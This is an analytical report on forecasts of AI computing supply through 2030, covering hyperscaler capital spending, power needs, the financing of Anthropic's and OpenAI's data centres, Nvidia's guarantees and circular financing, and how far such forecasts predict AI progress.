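OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's compute, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected this to continue. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said in testimony that OpenAI's compute spending would reach $50 billion in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. With better chips, that implies another roughly fourfold increase in their computing power.

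Epoch AI illustrates the limit with a simple calculation. Suppose the two companies together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their computing each year while the world's stock triples. Their share then rises by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five:

20% × (4 / 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

After that, they can grow only as fast as the stock does.

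The illustration assumes that the stock keeps tripling, which the consensus does not support. At the growth rates in the table, the two companies' 20% share at the end of 2025 becomes about 31% a year later and 57% at the end of 2027. In 2028 they would need more chips than exist. Starting from 15%, the bottom of Epoch AI's estimate, they would need nearly all the chips by the end of 2028. If their computing grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, they would reach the limit in 2029.

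In practice they would slow down earlier, because Google and Meta need many of their own chips and other developers also want to grow. Epoch AI points out that the room for scaling runs out sooner if four or five developers all grow at this rate.

Fourfold growth at the leading developers and flat capex at the hyperscalers can't both last beyond about 2028. Most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to cloud companies, so if the developers keep finding the money to grow, the cloud companies will have to spend more than analysts expect. Otherwise, the developers' growth will slow. Epoch AI thinks that within a few years leading developers will grow more slowly, dominate the industry, or both. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies would still be adding better chips and could use their existing ones to research and train new models.

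### Lead times and power

In September 2025, before capex growth accelerated, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that scaling would slow even without a shortage of money, because larger projects take longer to finish. Investors unsure of their returns prefer to build one data centre, sell what it produces and look at the results before funding the next, so longer projects delay each new investment.

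If each step multiplies compute by ten and takes T years, compute grows by a factor of 10^(1/T) a year, which is tenfold for one-year steps, 3.2-fold for two-year steps and 2.2-fold for three-year steps. Investors can shorten the steps by approving the next project before they know how the last one turned out, but then they risk much more money on a forecast.

So far they seem willing to take that risk. At the end of September 2026 Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, according to Fitzgerald, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas and Louisiana from 2028 and 2029. Construction has not obviously slowed either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every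 ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year. But the sites now opening were approved a year or two ago. 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* reported that Morgan Stanley raised its spending forecasts in July 2026 partly because data centres were taking longer to build, up to three years. Epoch AI's prediction was early, at least for spending, though it may still prove right.

Electricity is a smaller obstacle to the consensus forecast than to forecasts well above it. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. If new chips do 40% more computing per gigawatt each year, the stock of chips in the table would need about 120 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and 180 at the end of 2030. Morgan Stanley similarly expects capacity at five large companies, including SpaceX, to grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 120 in 2028. The consultancy McKinsey,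 quoted by The Information, projects that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030.

If the stock of AI computing capacity instead quadrupled every year after 2027, and computing per watt improved 1.4-fold a year, power demand would grow 2.9-fold a year (4 / 1.4). It would pass 240 gigawatts in 2028 and reach about 2,000 gigawatts in 2030, some 13 times McKinsey's projection. Nobody has published a plausible plan for supplying that much power.

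### Can the companies pay for more?

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that capex would take 92% of their operating cash flow in 2026, up from 41% in 2023 (New Kerala, *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power*, 2026). By the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were all spending more than they took in. In figures compiled by Reuters and cited by The Next Web (2026), the five companies' capex rises by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow rises by only about $340 billion. The consensus for capex has risen since then, and in Vanguard's figures the increase over the same two years is about $680 billion.

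*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a projection by Jim Fontanelli of the research firm Arete that the four largest hyperscalers will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate in cash. The $1.8 trillion is hard to reconcile with the companies' own plans, because in October they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 alone and more in 2027. Fontanelli may have counted only part of their spending, so his projection is better evidence that there will be a shortfall than of its size.

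The gap would close fairly soon if spending levelled off. If operating cash flow at the five companies roughly equals their capex in 2026, at about $780 billion, and keeps growing 23% a year, it will reach about $960 billion in 2027, $1.2 trillion in 2028 and $1.8 trillion in 2030. Consensus capex is about $140 billion above that cash flow in 2027, roughly equal to it in 2028 and a third below it by 2030. The credit rating firm S&P Global Ratings expects something similar. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the firm forecasts negative free cash flow at six companies in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery only in 2029. The firm generally assumes in its models that capex growth slows from 2028, which partly explains the recovery.

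The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on growth for companies that don't want to borrow. If they spent all their operating cash flow on capex every year, their spending would grow 23% a year and the compute they bought about 1.6-fold a year (1.23 × 1.3). That is faster than the consensus implies for the end of the decade but far below fourfold. Faster growth would require money from lenders or shareholders.

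By early June 2026, the five companies had raised $255 billion that year by selling bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025 (Axios, *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers*, 2026). Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares. Baynes (2026), a strategist at Vanguard, found that the five had issued about $35 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. One of the bonds matures in 100 years. Baynes describes the companies as exceptionally strong borrowers and sees no threat to their solvency. S&P Global thinks the boom does not yet have the kind of financing that made the dot-com build-out fragile, but it considers the shift from spending cash to borrowing the main risk.

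### The Anthropic loans

Lenders were willing to finance computing for Anthropic even though, unlike Alphabet, it had little history of stable income. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing those plans, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

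About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo, an asset manager, lend to a company set up only for this deal. The company buys the systems as they arrive, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the loans with the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the systems. Broadcom, which earns money from every TPU system, has also promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, reportedly up to $29 billion.

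The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection, but investors still lent it, at 8.5% interest. The largest protected part of the debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. Broadcom's promise is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

Developers are borrowing another $15.2 billion to build data centres at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, the debt carries 7.75% interest even with Google's support, so lenders evidently still see considerable risk.

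Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. The loans are good evidence for this, because investors lent more than five times Anthropic's annual revenue for equipment that would take years to pay for itself, and some did so without a guarantee. The loans are weaker evidence about the years after 2028. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want the arrangement to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the prices of the first deals, that would cost about $700 billion for computing systems and $210 billion for buildings, around 18 times as much as investors have lent so far. Suppliers would have to guarantee much of it, and many of those guarantees could fall due at once if AI revenue fell short of expectations.

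Smaller cloud companies find money harder to raise. According to The Information's account of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, capital is the main bottleneck in the build-out, ahead of compute. American Century mentions reports that financing had fallen through for a $4 billion CoreWeave data centre. These companies have no income from businesses such as search or online retail to cover their interest payments if AI disappoints. Their difficulties can be consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion, because a shortage of capital at weaker companies need not limit the total build-out as long as stronger ones can take over their orders.

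Fourfold growth would be too expensive even for the strongest borrowers. Capex would have to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2027 to about $3.4 trillion in 2028, which is about $2.2 trillion more than the five companies' projected operating cash flow. By comparison, the highest estimate Baynes cites for all AI-related borrowing in 2026 is $570 billion. By 2030, annual capex would be about $32 trillion, more than a quarter of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

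*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. That date is plausible if spending stays flat. With better price-performance alone, compute would take 20 years to grow 3,000-fold if price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, and 31 years if it improved 1.3-fold a year.

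### Are the flat years placeholders?

Many people who follow the industry don't believe capex will level off. Analysts' forecasts have been far too low since 2023, and the further ahead they looked, the more they underestimated. Barron's quotes Kindig, the analyst who owns Nvidia shares, calling the first estimates for 2026 "laughably low" and those for the next year "still too low". The consensus also shows capex dipping in 2029 and recovering in 2030. It's hard to think of a reason for this, so the dip probably comes from rounding, or from fewer analysts publishing estimates that far ahead. On this view, analysts have little information about 2029 and carry forward the last figure they trust until companies tell them more.

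The consensus estimate for 2027 may be too low. In August Morgan Stanley called the consensus of $1.2 trillion conservative and thought spending could reach $1.4 trillion, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓，2027年增幅预计达29%* (2026). The companies have since said they will spend more in 2027, and Amazon said "meaningfully more". They have said less about 2028. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, but that doesn't require higher capex in 2028, because the world's stock of chips grows about 1.8-fold that year even under the consensus forecast of flat capex. Google's $924 billion of commitments doesn't necessarily imply higher capex either. Spread over four years, it comes to about $230 billion a year, less than the $301 billion that analysts already expect Alphabet to spend in 2027.

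Upward revisions don't always mean more computing, either. In July Morgan Stanley raised its spending forecasts for 2027 and 2028 by 9% and 10%, and one of the main reasons was a rise of about 20% in the cost of GPUs. If GPUs take half of capex, that price rise adds 10% to capex for the same number of chips.

Suppliers forecast much higher spending in 2030. AMD's $2 trillion forecast covers only data-centre computing chips, while Nvidia has spoken of $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year for all AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. The two forecasts may be roughly consistent. Business Journal Daily's *AI Boom Will Drive Data Center Capital Expenditures to $1.7T by 2030* gives Dell'Oro's estimate that servers with AI chips could take about two thirds of data-centre spending by 2030, and $2 trillion is two thirds of $3 trillion. Both companies benefit from high forecasts, and it isn't always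 clear what Nvidia's figures include. In August 2025 Huang said the four largest cloud companies were spending $600 billion a year, but Nvidia later told SiliconANGLE (2025), in response to a question, that the number was for the whole industry.

AI computing would grow more slowly than it has recently even if spending reached the top of the suppliers' range. If worldwide spending rises from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $4 trillion in 2030, it grows 41% a year. With price-performance improving 1.3-fold a year, companies would buy about 1.8 times as much compute each year. The stock would reach roughly 830 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 1.8 times the figure in the table, and would still be growing 1.9-fold a year. But if OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the stock and their compute grows fourfold a year, they would still need more chips than exist at some point in 2028.

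In their worst recent error, analysts forecast only about 40% of the likely outcome two years ahead. Repeating that error would have a larger effect, but only briefly. Suppose capex is $1.4 trillion in 2027 and the consensus for each later year is also only 40% of what companies spend, which puts spending at $3 trillion in 2028. The stock of computing power then grows about 2.6-fold in 2028, but growth falls to 1.7-fold in 2029 and 1.6-fold in 2030 because spending levels off again at a higher amount. Fourfold growth requires spending to keep multiplying, and no published forecast for 2030 shows that.

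Past investment booms also peaked at a limited share of GDP. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment in the United States to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, and puts the peak of earlier build-outs of general-purpose technologies at 2% to 5%. Going from 2.8% to 5% would multiply spending by 1.8, not counting GDP growth. That is less than one year of the threefold annual increases in spending that fourfold growth requires.

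The forecasts for the flat years could also be too high. S&P Global found that investment booms usually end with a period of lower spending, after the return on new projects falls below the cost of financing them. The consensus forecast includes no such period. If capex halved in 2029, companies would still add about 58 million H100-equivalents that year, and the total stock of computing power would grow 28%.

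## Can the forecasts be used as evidence about future AI progress?

The forecasts can be used as evidence, but mostly about how much computing AI developers will have over the next one to three years. They add little evidence about what AI models will be able to do, because the abilities a developer gets from a given amount of compute are much harder to predict than the amount of compute.

Nvidia's August 2026 forecast put fiscal 2028 revenue about 22% above the analysts' consensus. If none of the difference came from higher prices, customers would buy 22% more computing from Nvidia than analysts had expected. Chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that is less than three months of growth. Under the 2022 scaling law, using 22% more compute for a training run would lower the reducible loss by about 3%. The 22% difference is also small compared with the uncertainty about how quickly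 better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. Epoch AI's interval for that reduction runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, a range of almost a factor of three.

A forecaster who had extended the trend in chip sales would have learned even less from Nvidia's 70% figure. 2.5-fold growth in computing already implied that spending would rise 68% to 92%, depending on which of Epoch AI's two rates of price-performance improvement is used. Although the figure was news to stock analysts, it mainly confirmed to this forecaster that suppliers could keep up for another year.

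### One plan, several forecasts

Several forecasts that agree are stronger evidence than a single forecast only if each could be wrong without the others being wrong too. Suppose OpenAI decides that it needs another gigawatt. It signs a contract with a cloud company, which raises its capex guidance and tells Nvidia how many chips it will want. Nvidia raises its revenue outlook and orders more wafers, and TSMC considers those orders when it sets its own capex. Stock analysts then raise their estimates for all three companies, and a model like Lee and Greenbaum's turns the estimate for Nvidia into a worldwide total. All five forecasts have gone up because of one decision, so they are all too high if OpenAI has overestimated demand from its customers.

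The loss of information depends on the correlation between the forecasters' errors, ρ. If n forecasts are equally good, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. Four forecasts with unrelated errors count as four. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.6, and with 0.8 as about 1.2. Nobody has published a value of ρ for AI forecasts, but nearly all of them have been too low together since 2023, which suggests that it is high.

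The contracts behind the forecasts come largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, so forecasts of future demand depend on these two companies much more than current use does. Parekh, in *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, quotes The Information's finding that they account for about half of the $2 trillion backlog at the four largest American cloud providers. OpenAI alone made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog in early 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). By Epoch AI's estimate, the two developers used only 15% to 20% of the AI computing running at the end of 2025.

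On 8 October 2026, share prices showed the same dependence. The Financial Times reported that day that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that shares fell during the day by 8% at the cloud company CoreWeave, 6% at Oracle, 5% at AMD and Broadcom, and 3% at Nvidia. The difference between the two revenue figures reportedly came from different ways of counting sales through cloud partners, so OpenAI's business may not have changed.

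Some commentators think this concern is exaggerated. Bob Evans (2026), in *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion*, argues that each cloud company has a broad and diverse set of customers. Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers partly support this. They grew 138% in the year to July 2026 and made up 45% of its data-centre revenue. But Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes part of that growth to hyperscalers renting from smaller cloud companies, so some of the apparently separate demand comes from the same buyers.

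Even the measurements used to check the forecasts rely on some of the same sources as the forecasts. Epoch AI (2026), for example, estimates who owns Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and capex figures. This is a smaller problem, because a company's reported sales are much more reliable than its expectations.

### Circular financing

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier gives customers money or credit that they then spend on its products. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on Nvidia systems. At a gross margin of 75%, the systems cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and owns part of the developer, but the cash for the purchase came from Nvidia. An analyst who extends the revenue trend will count the sale as ordinary demand.

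Kress said on Nvidia's August 2026 earnings call that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. Even if all of that money had come back as orders within one year, it would have been only about 12% of the roughly $408 billion in revenue that Nvidia's August forecast implied for fiscal 2027. Direct investment is therefore too small to explain most of Nvidia's growth.

Nvidia's guarantees could matter more. In August the company disclosed guarantees of up to $108.5 billion. Of this, $3.5 billion covered data-centre leases at smaller cloud companies, and the other $105 billion supports PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is building and OpenAI will lease. By November the maximum had risen to about $118 billion, but Nvidia had paid nothing as of 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

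If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia has promised to cover defined parts of the lease and power payments and some of any loss in the site's value, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. The guarantee takes effect in stages as data centres open between 2028 and 2030, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reported that Kress later said financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment must be under way before the guarantee applies. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of hardware installed there, so revenue from one generation could exceed the whole guarantee.

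Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) describes the main criticism, which is that Nvidia is using its profits to support customers that lose money, and that the links between them could put the wider financial system at risk. Rooprai and Bautzer (2026), in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, note that financing the infrastructure around its chips helps Nvidia increase demand for them. The investor Tunguz (2026) counts $581 billion of commitments, guarantees, leases and equity, and calls it funding for Nvidia's buyers. That overstates the support, because almost half of the total is money Nvidia has promised to pay its own suppliers.

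Kress answered the critics in August: "some will call this circular financing. We see it differently." She argued that the developers had proven technology and rapidly growing use, and that other customers could use the hardware. She said the developers that Nvidia supports with its own balance sheet would provide about a quarter of its business in the next year. The rest would come from companies with investment-grade credit or customers backed by such companies.

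Her answer addresses Nvidia's risk better than it addresses whether the forecasts are independent. Microsoft has excellent credit and will probably pay for its chips, but if it ordered them to serve OpenAI, the order still depends on OpenAI's plans.

As a rough estimate, losing the supported developers would remove a quarter of the revenue Nvidia forecast in August, or about $175 billion. Customers' own forecasts implied revenue of about $815 billion, so about $640 billion would remain. That would still be growth of 57%, compared with the 70% that Nvidia thought it could supply. The loss would be larger if cloud companies also cancelled orders meant for the same developers.

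According to Gerut, the guarantee was $105 billion instead of the rumoured $250 billion, and one investment manager thought investors took the lower figure as a sign of less demand, although it also meant less risk for Nvidia.

Circular financing is a smaller problem for someone forecasting AI than for someone buying Nvidia shares, because a chip that Nvidia helped pay for can train a model as well as any other chip. But the financing makes it less certain how long the purchases will continue.

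### Self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast of computing supply can also help cause the supply it predicts. Huang gave this as a reason for publishing the 70% figure. He said customers, shareholders and suppliers were committing a lot of resources, and he wanted them to have the same information. A memory maker that believes Nvidia will grow 70% is more likely to build a factory, and a lender is more likely to finance a data centre. Nvidia has also arranged for six investment firms to set up financing platforms that should raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

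Suppose suppliers build 40 units of capacity whatever Nvidia forecasts, plus 0.6 units for every unit it forecasts:

capacity built = 40 + 0.6 × forecast

During a shortage, when customers buy everything suppliers make, a good forecasting record may reflect Nvidia's influence over its suppliers as well as its knowledge of demand. For example, if Nvidia forecasts 100 and suppliers build 100, the forecast is exactly right. If Nvidia instead forecasts 120 with no new information about demand, and suppliers build 112, the forecast is only 7% too high.

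If suppliers build capacity because they believe a demand forecast, that forecast can still help predict AI progress, since developers can train and run models on the added capacity. Better models might then bring in the revenue that justifies the forecast. But belief in a forecast can also raise prices. If buyers all order more memory and factories can't expand in time, spending reaches the predicted level but buys less computing than predicted.

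If lenders lost confidence, construction would slow, but the chips already installed would remain and would probably become cheaper to rent. Developers that survived could have plenty of computing for a year or two after investment collapsed.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The best-known use of supply forecasts in AI forecasting is the one Dean made for the *AI 2027* scenario. Published in April 2025, it projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow tenfold by December 2027, from 10 million to 100 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.25 times a year. Dean split the growth into two parts:

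growth in computing produced = growth in chip output × growth in chip efficiency = 1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2

Chip output is measured by area of silicon, and efficiency is computing speed per unit of area. The 1.35 for efficiency is Epoch AI's historical trend. The 1.65 for output comes from the two steps that Dean expected to limit production, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for its memory to grow at the same rate. Dean assumed that both companies would exceed these rates and double output each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

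Those two adjustments nearly cancel, so Dean's figure for chip output is almost the same as the suppliers'. If *AI 2027* and TSMC agree about chip supply, their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond TSMC's plan.

The table compares Dean's stock with Epoch AI's records, in millions of H100-equivalents. Figures with an asterisk assume that chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The last column allows three to six months between a chip's sale and the start of its operation.

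| End of year | Dean's forecast | All chips sold | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 21 | 12 to 16 |
| 2026 | 40 | 56* | 34 to 44* |
| 2027 | 100 | 143* | 90 to 114* |

Dean's forecast is about 30% too low for both 2026 and 2027 when compared with chips sold. This is the closer comparison because Dean's totals are close to the sum of all chips produced. Compared with chips in operation, the forecast looks accurate for both years. Dean also expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, while Goldman Sachs's later estimates range from $765 billion to about $1 trillion.

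The scenario was less accurate about capability. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that compute growth in 2025 was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run, but that progress across all its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

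Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute. Counting every prediction equally would have raised the average pace to 75%, but AI Futures Project averaged by category so that compute would not dominate. It explained that most of its uncertainty about when AI will reach a given level is about how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

Events in 2026 also support that view. The world's stock of AI chips probably grew slightly more slowly than in 2025, yet OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster. Even a perfect forecast of the chip stock would not have predicted how quickly the loss fell in either year.

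The total also doesn't show how much computing the leading developer will have. Dean expected that developer's compute to grow 40-fold, because the world's stock would grow tenfold and the developer's share of it would grow fourfold. A forecaster could predict the stock correctly and still be wrong by a factor of four about the compute of the company most likely to build the best model.

### Which signals deserve the most weight?

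A statement about future computing is more credible when the speaker would lose something by being wrong. The table ranks common signals from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Signal | What the speaker loses if demand fails | Period it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Market-size statement | Some credibility | Three to five years |
| Company guidance | Credibility with shareholders, though managers can revise it each quarter | One year, sometimes up to two |
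| Signed purchase commitment | The minimum payment in the contract | One to three years, sometimes longer |
| Construction seen by satellite | Money already spent on the site | Six months to two years |
| Chips shipped | The purchase price, already paid or owed | Three to six months until they run, then several years of use |

Nvidia made two forecasts of very different strength on an earnings call in November 2025. According to Rev's *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, it had "visibility" of $500 billion in revenue from two generations of chips through the end of 2026, which presumably reflected orders and customers' plans. It also estimated that the world would be building $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI infrastructure a year by the end of the decade. The second forecast is more relevant to predicting AI progress by 2030, but it is weaker evidence because Nvidia has no obligation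 to anyone if it proves wrong.

An announced deal may be no firmer than a market-size statement. Fortune (2025) reported that, as of December 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI still had not signed the $100 billion partnership they had announced. Nvidia's orders to its suppliers are much firmer, because it buys parts more than a year ahead and often cannot cancel.

Signed contracts also differ in how firmly they commit the buyer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) adds up OpenAI's signed contracts to $730 billion and finds no published cancellation terms for most of them. Even a contract the buyer cannot cancel guarantees only as much spending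 as the buyer can afford, and Anthropic's minimum is more than four times its annualised revenue in July 2026.

Purchase commitments provide little evidence about the years after 2028. Of the $279 billion that Nvidia had promised suppliers by July 2026, $267 billion is due by January 2029 and only $12 billion later. Analysts' forecasts of capex also level off in 2028, so forecasts for 2029 and 2030 are based on very little firm information.

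Satellite images are valuable because they depend less on what companies choose to disclose. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates each site's power capacity from images, public disclosures and permits. Its growth trend for the largest site is based on only ten past observations. Images of a building also can't show which chips are inside or who will use them.

Counts of chips shipped describe computing that already exists, so they are the best basis for forecasting the next few months. They are still estimates, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* derives from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and press reports.

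### The case for and against using them

The best reason to use suppliers' forecasts is that suppliers know things outsiders don't. Nvidia sees its customers' plans before the public does, and Huang said that securing land, power and buildings can take two or three years. Nvidia also backs its forecast with purchases it would have to pay for even if demand fell short. An independent researcher who extends a trend hasn't seen those plans and has no money at risk.

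The best reason to distrust the forecasts as evidence about AI progress is that the money behind them depends on commercial results, which can be good even if progress is slow. A cloud company can earn a good return from chips that select advertisements, and Nvidia can meet a revenue forecast because memory became more expensive. The forecasters also benefit from high figures and take much of their information from one another, so a fifth forecast that agrees with four others adds little evidence.

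Suppliers benefit from optimism about demand, so their weak forecasts are more informative than their strong ones. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that Nvidia would publish a strong forecast 95% of the time if demand were going to be strong and 70% of the time if it were going to be weak. Someone who starts out 60% confident of strong demand should become 67% confident after a strong forecast, but only 20% confident after a weak one. If Nvidia cut its outlook while its customers still had money and powered data center space, that would be an early sign that compute growth was about to slow.
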